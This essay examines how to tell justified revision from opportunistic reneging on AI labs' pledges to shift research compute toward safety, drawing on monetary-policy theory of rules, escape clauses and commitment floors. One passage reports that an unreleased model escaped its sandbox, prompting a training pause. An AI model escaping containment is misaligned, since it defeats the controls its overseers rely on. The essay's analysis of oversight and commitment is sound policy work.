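# Telling justified revision from opportunistic reneging on AI safety commitments

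## What is promised and why it may be broken

The companies that build the most advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), divide their research between capability and safety. Capability research makes models better at tasks. Safety research looks for ways to keep models from doing harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing goals their developer never intended. Both need skilled people and compute, which is time on the specialised chips that train and run models. A developer's safety share is the fraction of its research compute or research labor that goes to safety work, counting the labor of AI systems as well as people.

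A reallocation pledge is a promise to raise the safety share by a stated amount, at a stated time or level of capability. Suppose a lab spends 6 percent of its research compute on safety and promises 40 percent once AI systems do most of its research. The starting figure is realistic, since Anthropic estimated its share at about 6 percent for one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Until AI systems do most of the research, the promise requires almost nothing of the lab. Once they do, the lab has to move about a third of its research compute from other work to its safety teams.

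As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have a pledge of this kind in force. The nearest precedent is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, according to Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. More recent commitments are about other things. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced one unilateral step, which was to give outside "embedded evaluators" employee-like access to the company (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November he added a 14-day wait between training a frontier-advancing model and using it for capability research (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The voluntary accord that six AI firms signed with President Trump in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight,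 according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Outsiders are still asking developers to commit compute to safety. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, posted on 19 November 2026, called on developers to promise a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the ECI, an index of model capability on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The post suggests that no big lab had already made a similar commitment, but it doesn't prove this.

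### Why promise later instead of acting now

If safety research is worth 40 percent of a lab's effort, why doesn't the lab devote 40 percent to it today? The usual answer is that research labor is becoming easier to reassign. When people did all the research, a lab that wanted six times as much safety work had to find, hire and train the researchers. An AI system that can do research needs only chips, and the lab can move those to a different problem next week.

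The change is well under way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). The evaluation nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and it attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

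Anthropic describes an experiment that shows why a lab might expect much more from its safety compute in a year or two. The experiment was on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, so this is still some way short of automating safety research.

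Labs can also move resources quickly when they want to. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and shifted resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the developments behind the decision took place in the preceding several weeks.

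There is a decent argument against waiting, though. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a lab that splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers while AI takes over more and more of the research. Compute doubles every six months in the main scenario, so a constant share supports twice as much safety work half a year later. Gan still finds that when safety compute is taken from customers, it should be larger early on, relative to the compute customers keep, because knowledge gained early lowers the danger at every later step. This result can fail if the productivity of safety research rises fast enough. A lab that puts off most of its safety work is betting both on that exception and on keeping its promise to do the work later.

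### Time inconsistency and temptation

Economists have long studied the second bet. In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a planner can choose the best available plan, learn nothing new, and still want to abandon it when it is time to act. Economists call this time inconsistency. For example, a teacher announces an exam so that the class will study. By the morning of the exam the students have studied, and holding it would only create marking, so the teacher would now rather cancel. Students who expect this won't study, so the teacher would have done better without the power to cancel.

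Monetary policy is the standard application. A central bank announces low inflation, and firms and workers set prices and wages accordingly. Once they have, the bank can raise employment somewhat by allowing more inflation than it announced. Firms and workers learn to expect this, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra employment. Kocherlakota (2016) writes in *Rules versus discretion* that Kydland and Prescott's work persuaded most academic economists that central banks should follow rules set in advance. Kocherlakota, who sat on the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, disputes that consensus, but his own model keeps the core problem that the bank may want a different level of inflation from the one that is best for society.

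A reallocation pledge has the same structure, because the developer gets much of the benefit of promising early. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. A pledge could attract people in the same way, and they would have joined long before it fell due. The lab's case is worse than the teacher's, because the students have already learned the material when the exam is cancelled, whereas the safety research hasn't been done when the lab breaks its pledge.

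Whether a developer keeps a pledge also depends on temptation, which here means the gap between the safety share the developer prefers when the pledge falls due and the share that would be best for society. Rivals widen this gap. Anthropic recently delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz quotes Amodei as calling that delay very substantial in a race where US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

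Gan's model allows a rough estimate of how much the example pledge would slow the lab. In the model's baseline, the pace of capability research varies with the square root of its compute. Raising the safety share of research compute from 6 to 40 percent cuts the capability share from 94 to 60 percent, which slows capability research by about a fifth. After a year, the lab is about two months behind where it would have been. If its lead was a few months, it may have lost most of it.

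The lab could instead leave capability research alone and use chips that now serve customers. To reach 40 percent that way, it would have to expand its total research compute by more than half. Gan notes that Anthropic has described its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and said that demand for it has historically exceeded supply. Each chip moved to safety research therefore probably means a lost sale.

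A pledge with a trigger like the example's also takes effect at close to the worst possible time for the person who has to honor it. It applies when AI does most of the research, which is also when capability research yields the most. Automated capability labor is then hard to give up for the same reason that automated safety labor was worth waiting for. In Gan's scenario, the same compute does research ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start.

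None of this makes a broken promise inevitable. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. That is a chief executive's account of his own company, but the six-week delay is a concrete case of a lab accepting a disadvantage that no rule imposed on it.

### Two kinds of change

A justified revision is a change that serves the pledge's original purpose, given evidence that was not available when the developer made the pledge. Opportunistic reneging is a change the developer makes because keeping the pledge now goes against its own interests, whatever reason it gives.

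A single decision can combine justified revision with opportunistic reneging. Suppose the 40 percent pledge falls due, and new results mean that 30 percent would now be best for society, but the lab would prefer 15 percent because a rival is close. Its temptation is the gap between those two figures, 15 percentage points. Cutting to 30 percent would be a justified revision. If the lab cuts to 15 percent instead, the new results account for 10 points of the cut and the rival for the other 15, though the lab will presumably cite the results when it announces the change.

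A developer that wants to cut or drop a pledge has roughly six kinds of reason to choose from.

| Reason | What would have to be true | What kind of reason it is |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is lower than thought | Models are less dangerous at this level than the pledge assumed | Evidence about risk |
| Safety work is easier than thought | The same protection takes less labor | Evidence about difficulty |
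| Extra safety labor has stopped helping | Something other than labor now limits progress | Evidence about difficulty |
| Safety work speeds up capabilities | Safety projects also make models stronger | Disputed |
| Rivals have not followed | Other labs kept their safety shares low | Disputed |
| Money is short | The developer cannot pay for what it promised | A cost to the developer; disputed as a ground for revision |

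A lab with no rivals and unlimited funds would still want to know whether risk had fallen, whether safety work had become easier, and whether more of it still did any good. This suggests that these reasons concern the purpose of the pledge. But they don't all clearly support a cut in safety compute. If safety work has become easier, each unit of compute provides more protection, which is a reason to use more of it where the remaining danger is large.

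A lab's claim that extra labor has stopped helping is plausible. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it, and the same could happen with safety results. More agents would then mostly produce findings that nobody reads. But reading findings is also safety labor, so the lab might keep its pledge by paying more people to do it.

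The spillover argument has a real basis. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers shift compute away from capabilities, and they count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. By that definition, part of a 40 percent safety share might not be safety work. The dispute is over whether the lab should then shrink the safety share or keep it and move it to projects that contribute less to capabilities. A lab that cites spillovers as a reason to cut the share, then gives the freed compute to capabilities research, undercuts its own argument.

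Rivals' behavior doesn't show how dangerous a lab's own models are, but it may affect how much good the lab can do by holding back alone. Developers do cite it as a reason to drop commitments. When Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development in February 2026, an executive questioned unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *anthropic eases ai safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

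Shortage of money is the weakest of the six reasons, though it has some force because a bankrupt lab does no safety research. The pledge is for 40 percent of the budget, whatever the budget's size. A shortage can therefore explain why the lab does less research of every kind, but the developer needs a further reason for cutting safety research more than proportionally.

### What outsiders cannot see

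Suppose the lab goes to 15 percent and announces that safety work turned out to be easier than expected. A lab that had found this out would make the same announcement as a lab that was afraid of its nearest rival. The developer holds the test results, internal forecasts and project records that could distinguish the two cases. Chan and Huamani point out that information about the technology and its risks has come mainly from the AI companies themselves. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic has said labs should do everything possible to narrow the gap between what they know and what the public knows.

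Even when outside researchers get unusually good access, much can stay hidden from the public. In the autumn of 2026, METR's researchers spent about eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, but Anthropic could give the same explanation for withholding embarrassing material.

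METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too. With evidence like this, a pledge can fail without anyone lying, because people tend to examine unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence, a habit psychologists call motivated reasoning. Suppose one test suggests the new model is safer than the lab had feared and another suggests it isn't. Most tests have flaws, so when someone reruns the unwelcome one, they find a flaw and the team sets the test aside. Nobody looks for the flaws in the welcome test. Each step is defensible, and the people who then vote to cut the safety share sincerely believe that the risk has fallen.

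This is a middle case between honest revision and bad faith. If the burden of keeping the pledge decided which test got the second look, the change counts as opportunistic reneging under the definition above, even though everyone involved is sincere. The question is whether the lab would have read the same evidence the same way if keeping the pledge had been no burden. Sincerity doesn't settle that, and the people at the lab may not know the answer themselves. Safety researchers can be biased in the opposite direction if their budgets depend on the pledge, because they then have their own reasons to find that the danger is as great as ever.

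## When a promise should allow exceptions

A pledge without exceptions would avoid the problem of biased reading, because no evidence could change what the lab had to do. But the lab would then have to hold its safety share at 40 percent even if everyone could see that 10 or 70 was right. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s, mostly for central banks, and they compare three arrangements. Under a fixed rule, a party does what it promised whatever happens. Under discretion, it does what seems best at the time. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) describes discretion as a kind of rule that gives no guarantees about future behavior. A rule with an escape clause lets the party depart from it under stated conditions, usually with some loss of money, reputation or freedom of action, called the invocation cost.

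### What the monetary models found

The argument for binding a central bank is clearest in a second paper by Barro and Gordon (1983), *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*. The policymaker in their model wants what the public wants. The harm from inflation grows with its square, but inflation above what people expected does some good, for instance by lowering unemployment. The net harm in each period is (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and a and b are positive weights.

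Under discretion, the policymaker takes expectations as given and minimizes cost by choosing π = b/a. People expect that, so the inflation brings no benefit and the cost is b²/2a. Under a binding rule of zero inflation, the cost is zero. The lowest cost, −b²/2a, comes from promising zero inflation and then inflating by b/a while people still believe the promise. Since people come to expect this inflation, a policymaker who is free to break the promise ends up with the highest of the three costs, b²/2a.

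In this simple version, nobody learns anything before acting that would justify an exception. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, add events that nobody can foresee when writing a rule, such as wars, jumps in commodity prices and market panics. People don't understand these events well enough to write the right response to each one into the rule, so Flood and Isard propose a simple rule for normal times and discretion for abnormal ones. The central bank incurs a penalty whenever it overrides the rule, and this penalty has to be "large enough but not too large", so that the bank overrides the rule only after a big shock.

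The rule does some good even when the bank overrides it. Workers know the rule will probably hold, so they expect less inflation and ask for smaller raises. In Flood and Isard's model, average inflation is (1 − q)k/(a + q), where q is the probability that the bank follows the rule, k measures how far output falls short of what society wants, and a is the weight on stable prices relative to output. Under full discretion, q is zero and average inflation is k/a. If a is 1 and the bank follows the rule four times out of five, average inflation falls to a ninth of that.

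In the numerical case, with shocks spread evenly up to a maximum size and equal weights on prices and output, the mixture beats both alternatives only if the temptation, k, is smaller than the largest shock. When the temptation is larger than any likely shock, the plain rule is better.

Flexibility can also come from the person carrying out a promise, rather than from a written exception. In Lohmann (1992), *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The government can dismiss the banker, but only by accepting a loss. In ordinary times, that loss outweighs the benefit of dismissal. After an extreme shock, the benefit would be larger, so the banker gives way just enough to keep the job. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, points out that in equilibrium the government never dismisses the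 banker, so it never suffers the loss.

### A worked example

The next example follows the form of these models, with invented numbers. A developer has pledged a safety share of 40 percent. When the pledge falls due, news arrives about how much safety research is worth doing. The socially best share stays at 40 with probability 0.8, falls to 10 with probability 0.1, and rises to 70 with probability 0.1. The developer always wants 10 points less than the best share, so it prefers 30, 0 or 60, respectively. Society's loss is the squared distance between the actual share and the best one, and the developer's loss is the squared distance between the actual share and the one it prefers.

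If the developer must keep to 40 whatever happens, society loses nothing in ordinary times and 30² = 900 in each extreme case. The average loss is 0.1 × 900 + 0.1 × 900 = 180. If the developer has full discretion, it always misses by 10 points, so the loss is 10² = 100. With these numbers, an unbreakable promise is worse than no promise.

An escape clause would let the developer leave the pledge and choose any share, provided it incurs the invocation cost. It will use the clause when its own loss from staying at 40 is larger than that cost. In ordinary times that loss is 10² = 100. When the best share is 70, the developer prefers 60, so its loss is 20² = 400. When the best share is 10, it prefers 0, so its loss is 40² = 1,600.

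An invocation cost of 225 lies between 100 and 400, so the developer keeps the pledge in ordinary times and leaves it in both extreme cases. In those cases, the developer misses the best share by 10 points. Society's average loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20, much lower than under either alternative.

That figure assumes that someone else gains as much as the developer gives up, as with a fine. If nobody gains from what the developer gives up, society also loses 225 one time in five, which adds 45 on average and brings the total to 65. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, similarly argues that the best penalty for central banks hurts only the policymaker. His example is a salary cut that goes back into the government's budget. Flood and Isard suggest reduced bonuses or endless testimony before Congress.

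The size of the cost matters a great deal:

| Invocation cost | When the developer leaves the pledge | Society's average loss | Loss if the cost is pure waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | Always | 100 | 100 plus the cost |
| 100 to 400 | When the best share is 10 or 70 | 20 | 20 plus a fifth of the cost |
| 400 to 1,600 | Only when the best share is 10 | 100 | 100 plus a tenth of the cost |
| Above 1,600 | Never | 180 | 180 |

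If using the clause costs less than 100, the developer will pay and do as it likes. Between 400 and 1,600, a clause that looks strict leaves society no better off than no promise, because the developer will pay to cut its safety share but not to raise it. If the cost is also wasted, a clause costing between 800 and 1,600 is worse than the unbreakable rule. Above 1,600, the clause has no effect.

People designing a real pledge don't know these thresholds in advance. Obstfeld says uncertainty about how the economy works makes it hard to set the right penalty for a policymaker, and Flood and Isard think society may have to find it by experiment. A pledge that falls due only once leaves little room for experiments. There may also be no right penalty. If the temptation were 15 points instead of 10, the developer's loss from keeping the pledge would be 225 both in ordinary times and when the best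 share is 70, so no single penalty could separate the two cases.

Lohmann's 1992 arrangement gives a different result with the same numbers. Suppose a board controls the safety share and always wants 40, and the company can overrule it, but doing so adds 225 to the company's loss. When the best share is 10, the company wants 0. The board only has to lower the share to 15, because the company's loss is then 15² = 225 and overruling the board would not reduce it. The share ends up 5 points from the best one instead of 10. But when the best share is 70, the board raises the safety share only to 45. A board that cares more about the number than its purpose therefore limits cuts well but also holds back needed increases.

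### Why cuts come too easily

Flood and Isard assumed that the bank would override its rule after shocks of the same size in either direction. Lohmann (1990), in *Monetary Policy Strategies: A Correction*, showed that this assumption is inconsistent if the bank wants more output than the economy naturally produces. Such a bank already leans toward inflation, so a fairly small bad shock will make it ease, while only a large good shock will make it tighten. Alexius (1999), in *Inflation Rules with Consistent Escape Clauses*, worked out consistent thresholds for the model and found them highly asymmetric. The ninefold reduction in inflation above depends on the symmetric version, so it is at best a rough guide.

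A developer under temptation has the same bias. If the cost stays at 225 but the best share can be any number, the developer leaves the pledge whenever the share it prefers is more than 15 points from 40. It prefers a share 10 points below the best one, so it cuts the share once the best share drops below 35 but raises it only once the best share passes 65.

Society would like the developer to leave the pledge only when the best share is more than 10 points from 40, because the developer will miss the best share by 10 points whenever it chooses for itself. If the best share is 33, the developer pays the cost of using the clause and goes down to 23, which gives society a loss of 100 instead of the 49 from keeping the pledge. If the best share is 60, the developer stays at 40, which gives a loss of 400 instead of the 100 from using the clause.

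The remedy is to set different penalties for cutting the share and for raising it, as Obstfeld does for lowering and raising the value of a currency. In the example, a penalty of 400 for cuts and none for increases makes the developer leave the pledge exactly when society would want it to. A developer can get most of this benefit by promising *at least* 40 percent, since it then needs no permission to do more. In the version with three possible best shares, any penalty between 100 and 1,600 then brings the average loss down to 20, whereas a pledge of exactly 40 percent requires a penalty between 100 and 400.

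One detail of the monetary models doesn't apply to AI pledges. Obstfeld notes that even the best thresholds for his central bank let it devalue after smaller shocks than it would need to revalue, because the shortfall in employment that tempts the bank is a real problem for society, and a bad shock makes it worse. The developer's wish for 10 points less is a problem only for the developer, so whoever writes a pledge has no reason to allow for it.

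### When people expect the clause to be used

Obstfeld's main warning is that a clause allowing exceptions can fail even with the right penalty for using it. In his example, a country fixes its exchange rate, but the policymaker may devalue in a crisis and accept a personal penalty. Workers settle their wages before they know whether a devaluation is coming, and they ask for more if they think one is likely. Higher wages raise unemployment at the fixed exchange rate, so a smaller shock is enough to make the policymaker accept the penalty and devalue. The workers' expectation therefore helps cause the devaluation, and if they had expected no devaluation, that might have proved correct too.

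In one of Obstfeld's numerical examples, the best clause leads to devaluation in 13.5 percent of periods. The same clause can also lead to a second outcome, in which the country devalues in 44.6 percent of periods. Obstfeld compares regimes by how much larger the economy's shocks would have to be to do the same damage under an ideal binding rule. They would have to be 190 percent larger to match the good outcome, 216 percent larger to match an exchange rate that can never change, and 265 percent larger to match the bad outcome. A country that can't be sure of getting the good outcome might reasonably prefer no clause.

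A tougher policymaker does not necessarily solve this. Obstfeld considers one who is less willing to accommodate expectations and finds three possible outcomes. In the worst, the country devalues nearly all the time and is hardly better off than under full discretion. He finds an example with a single outcome only when the temptation is small and the policymaker is fairly tough.

Expectations could affect whether a developer keeps a safety pledge. If rivals expect a lab to drop its pledge, they may see little point in holding back, and a closer race makes the pledge harder to keep. If a lab has promised compute for safety research, researchers who doubt that it will arrive may prepare no projects for it, or leave. When the pledge falls due, the lab can then truthfully say that it has no good use for the compute.

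In the worked example, a small rise in temptation makes the clause worse than an unbreakable rule. With a penalty of 225 for departing from the pledge, the developer keeps it in ordinary times as long as its temptation is below 15 points. If doubts about the pledge raise the temptation from 10 points to 16, the developer accepts the penalty in ordinary times and cuts its share to 24. When the best share is 70, it prefers 54, but that is too close to 40 to justify the penalty, so it stays at 40. When the best share is 10, it goes to zero. Society's average loss is 0.8 × 256 + 0.1 × 900 + 0.1 × 100, or about 305, compared with 180 under the unbreakable rule and 20 under the clause before the temptation rose.

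Expectations might not have this effect, since a rival that expects the lab to *keep* its pledge might speed up to take advantage. But the possibility that they would is a reason to set the penalty for a cut well above the minimum. If the pledge is for at least 40 percent, a penalty of 1,000 still lets the developer cut when the best share is 10 percent. In ordinary times, its temptation would have to reach about 32 points before it accepted that penalty. This works only if little of the penalty is waste.

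### The gold standard as a rule with an exception

Britain fixed the price of gold in pounds in 1717 and kept to that price until 1931, with two long interruptions. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that the promise to keep this price allowed for the interruptions. A government could stop exchanging paper money for gold during a major war, on the understanding that it would return to the old price afterward. In their formal version, the suspension lasts for the war plus a delay that is the same after every war. A government that chooses to wait longer is using discretion instead of following the rule.

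The first interruption began in February 1797, when the government allowed the Bank of England to stop paying out gold. The country banks had suffered a run, and France was threatening to invade. People expected the suspension to last for months, but it lasted until 1821, six years after the fighting ended. The Bank asked for more time as planned dates for resuming gold payments approached in 1816 and 1818. Bordo and Kydland count these postponements as discretion and add that each one made the public less sure that payments would ever resume.

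Still, Britain did return to the old price in 1821, and again in 1925 after suspending payments in the First World War. Bordo and Kydland suggest that the success of the first return was one reason Britain could pay for so much of that war with debt and paper money. If so, a government that uses an exception and then honors its terms can use it more easily the next time.

The United States came closer to not returning to gold. The federal government issued paper "greenbacks" during the Civil War without saying when people could exchange them for gold. Congress set the date in 1875, by a majority of one, and payments resumed in 1879 at the prewar price. Bordo and Kydland cite evidence from bond prices that investors mostly expected this. Bonds payable in greenbacks yielded less than bonds payable in gold, which makes sense only if buyers thought the greenback would rise.

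The exception worked partly because its trigger was hard to fake. Anyone could see whether Britain was at war, and a government was unlikely to start a war just to print money. This part of the gold rule is difficult to copy because the evidence that would justify cutting a safety share is mostly in the developer's hands. The planned return to the original terms is easier to copy. Britain kept the old gold price as its target during a suspension, and a pledge could keep its original share in the same way. For example, it could let a developer go down to 15 percent for six months, after which the share returns to 40 percent unless the developer makes its case again. The British delays after 1815 suggest that the pledge should also state the end date.

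Smaller adjustments were harder to judge than suspensions. The United States originally set the official value of gold at 15 times that of silver, and the market ratio later moved to about 15½. Changing the official ratio to 15½ would have been a technical correction, but Congress set it at 16. Bordo and Kydland leave open whether this was a mistake or deliberate, but they mention that gold-producing states had pressed for the change. A developer that has evidence for a cut to 30 percent but cuts to 15 percent is hard to judge for the same reason, because part of its explanation is true.

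The gold standard is a disputed model. Lohmann argues that it was so simple that leaving it did extraordinary damage to the economies involved. The return to gold in 1925 also took years of painful deflation. In an earlier version of their paper, from 1990, Bordo and Kydland say that many countries other than Britain and the United States treated the gold rule more as a desirable goal. Countries can evidently differ over whether the same text is a commitment or an aspiration.

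Governments face a similar problem with limits on budget deficits. In *Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks*, written for the International Monetary Fund during the Covid-19 pandemic, Gbohoui and Medas accept that rare disasters call for temporary departures from such limits. They want the process for these departures to be well specified and transparent, so that governments can't use a disaster to justify spending they wanted anyway.

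### Where the comparison with central banks fails

Once people have fixed their expectations, a central bank is tempted to create surprise inflation. Taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment too low, so unexpected inflation would make the public better off. Even a perfectly benevolent central banker would feel this temptation, which Barro and Gordon stress doesn't reflect any peculiarity in the policymaker's tastes.

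A perfectly benevolent developer would not be tempted to break its promise, at least in the worked example. The developer in the example wants a lower safety share because it keeps the revenue and the lead over its rivals, while most of the added risk falls on other people. So the example is closer to the problem of an employer with a self-interested employee than to the problem Kydland and Prescott described, in which the planner's goals never change.

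A developer therefore has less reason than a central bank to want a binding promise. Discretion leaves the central bank worse off by its own standards, because it gets inflation without the extra jobs. In the worked example, discretion gives the developer its preferred share every time. The developer will accept a clause with an invocation cost only in return for something else, such as better recruits or a government that holds off on regulation. If it writes the pledge itself, it will probably set that cost too low.

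A lab might want to be bound by a promise only if its rival is bound too. It would cut its share to 30 percent if a competitor were close, but it might sincerely prefer that both labs stay at 40. The only pledge it is willing to make might then be one with an escape clause for when rivals don't follow. The danger is that each lab treats the other's likely use of the clause as grounds for using its own, which is a two-player version of Obstfeld's bad outcome.

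Breaking a safety pledge also harms people in a different way from breaking a promise of low inflation. If nobody believes a central bank's promise, workers build high inflation into their wages, and the bank can then keep its promise only by causing unemployment, so much of the promise's value depends on people believing it. Safety research protects people whether or not they have heard of the pledge. A developer that keeps its pledge therefore does most of the good it promised even if nobody believed it would, and breaking the pledge harms people who never relied on it.

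### Who would make leaving costly

In monetary policy, the people who rely on a promise also punish a breach without meaning to. Workers who have lost money to surprise inflation ask for higher wages next time. A more mixed group relies on a safety pledge. Some employees joined the company because of promises like it, safety researchers plan projects around the compute, a government may have put off a law, and a rival may have made a matching pledge. Members of the public bear much of the risk, but they make no decision that depends on the pledge, so they have no equivalent of a wage demand. A developer that breaks a pledge will therefore mostly face consequences only if somebody decides to impose them.

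The central claim of Lohmann's theory is that a promise its maker can undo is credible only if some audience notices a breach and is able and willing to punish it. Audiences respond differently to escape clauses. Voters can remove a government, but they can't follow a technical excuse, so they punish justified and unjustified departures alike. Experts can tell the difference, but there are usually too few of them to inflict much punishment. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had both audiences. It regularly missed its target for money growth and explained why to a small circle of specialists, who accepted the explanations. Voters stood ready to punish the government if inflation rose too high, and the regional states guarded the bank's legal independence because they appointed most of its council.

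An AI developer's own research staff are probably its best expert audience, because they understand the excuse and are expensive to replace. But when safety researchers resign in protest, the penalty is wasteful because the safety work suffers too. Governments are more like Lohmann's voters, with a lot of power but little ability to judge whether 30 percent was the right number. Investors could well reward a cut in safety compute if it frees chips for paying customers, which would lower the penalty for invoking the exception.

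Reputation is also a weak substitute for a penalty when the policymaker cares little about the future. In Barro and Gordon's model, people expect high inflation for one period after a policymaker cheats, and then they trust the promise again. The gain from cheating now and the punishment in the next period are both b²/2a. Any discounting of the future therefore makes the punishment smaller than the gain, so reputation alone can't sustain a promise of zero inflation. It can sustain a weaker promise that allows some inflation, but the more the policymaker discounts the future, the closer the result comes to full discretion. A lab that expects the next two years to decide the race discounts what comes later very heavily. It may also face the decisive choice only once, whereas a central bank faces its choice every period.

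A developer that wanted to be believed could sign a contract requiring it to give outside safety researchers a set amount of compute for any cut below the pledged share. This penalty would hurt the developer without wasting the resources, and it would apply whether or not anyone was angry about the cut. The amount would have to be large. Gan's model gives a rough estimate that keeping the example pledge for a year sets the lab back about two months, so with a much smaller penalty the lab could break the pledge and still come out ahead.

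## Limiting discretion when only the developer sees the evidence

A contract that charges the developer for every cut treats an honest lab and an opportunistic one alike. Waiving the charge whenever new evidence supports a lower share would be better, but only the developer sees that evidence, so an opportunistic lab could claim the waiver too.

### An exception that nobody can check

Canzoneri (1985), in *Monetary policy games and the role of private information*, studied this problem for a central bank that makes a private forecast of how much money people will want to hold. If demand for money is about to rise, the bank should issue more to keep prices on course. A sensible rule would therefore let the bank adjust the money supply to its forecast. The public can see how much money the bank issued and, later, how much people wanted, but it never sees the forecast. A bank that issued too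 much can therefore always say it had expected more demand.

Oh and Garfinkel (1990), in *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information*, calculate how much the central bank would lie about its forecast in a variant of Canzoneri's model. If people believed its announcements, the bank would overstate its forecast by Δ/(1 + f), where Δ is the gap between the output the bank wants and the output the economy naturally produces, and f is the weight the bank puts on steady inflation relative to output. With a gap of 3 percent and f equal to 2, the overstatement is one percentage point. People expect this, so they ignore the announcement and build Δ/f of extra inflation into their wages, which is 1.5 points here and the same as they would expect from a bank with no rule.

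A safety pledge with this kind of clause fails in the same way. In the worked example, the best share is usually 40 percent, but it has a one in ten chance of being 10 and the same chance of being 70. The lab always wants 10 points less than the best share. Suppose the pledge lets the lab choose whatever share its evidence supports. When the best share is 40 percent, the lab wants 30, so it reports evidence for 30. If outsiders accept such reports, society's average loss is 100, exactly as under full discretion. Even if outsiders know that the lab takes 10 points off every figure, they can't use that knowledge when the pledge lets the lab act on its own report.

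The obvious alternative is to ignore the private evidence. In Oh and Garfinkel's model, fixed money growth beats discretion when the variance of the bank's forecast is below Δ²/(f(1 + f)), that is, when the bank's private knowledge matters little compared with its temptation. The worked example doesn't meet this condition, since an unbreakable commitment to 40 percent loses 180.

Oh and Garfinkel also mention a compromise in which the bank has to hit its target only on average over several periods. This reduces the extra inflation without removing it. A lab could similarly promise 40 percent on average over two years, so that it would have to make up for any cut. But a lab in a race would put the safety work off. If it did 15 percent in the first year, it would have to do 65 percent in the second, and few people would expect it to do so.

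### A floor, with freedom above it

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, looked for the best rule when the central bank's information stays private. In their benchmark case, the best inflation rate is θ/2, where θ is the bank's private information. A bank with full discretion would choose U + θ/2, where U is the natural rate of unemployment. It responds to its information by the right amount but always sets inflation too high by U, much as the lab always takes off 10 points.

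Athey and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, the best rule for such a bank is a simple legal cap on inflation, with free choice below it. More complicated rules, such as lowering next year's limit for a bank that chose high inflation this year, do no better. The stronger the temptation, the lower the cap should be. If the temptation is strong enough, the bank sets inflation at the cap whatever it knows, so it has no discretion.

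This result has two main conditions. What the bank learns in one period must be unrelated to what it learns in the next, and the probabilities of different values of θ must satisfy a regularity condition. Athey and colleagues give examples in which the second condition fails and the best rule does depend on the bank's past reports.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) reaches a similar answer for personal savings. A person decides in advance how much freedom to give their later self over spending. The later self maximizes θU(c) + βW(k), where c is what they spend, k is what remains for the future, and U and W are the satisfaction from each. Only the later self learns θ, which is how badly they need the money at that point. The earlier self would give θ the same weight but set β to 1, so a β below 1 measures temptation.

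The best commitment is then a minimum level of savings, provided that great needs are not too rare compared with small ones. Formally, F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) must not fall as θ rises, up to the point where the minimum starts to bind, where F(θ) is the probability of a need no greater than θ and f is its density. The minimum rises with the temptation. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, later corrected two of the paper's results. They showed that the best rule can require a person in great need to throw some money away in order to spend more.

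For a safety share, the equivalent of the inflation cap is a floor. The lab can choose any share above the floor without giving reasons, but it can't go below the floor whatever reasons it gives. Outsiders need to be able to see the share, but not the evidence behind it.

Amador and colleagues' explanation of why a minimum helps applies well here. Some choices are so extreme that no evidence could justify them. In the example, the best share is never below 10 percent, but the lab wants zero when the best share is 10. Anyone who sees a share of 5 percent therefore knows that it is too low, and a floor of 10 percent never blocks a justified cut.

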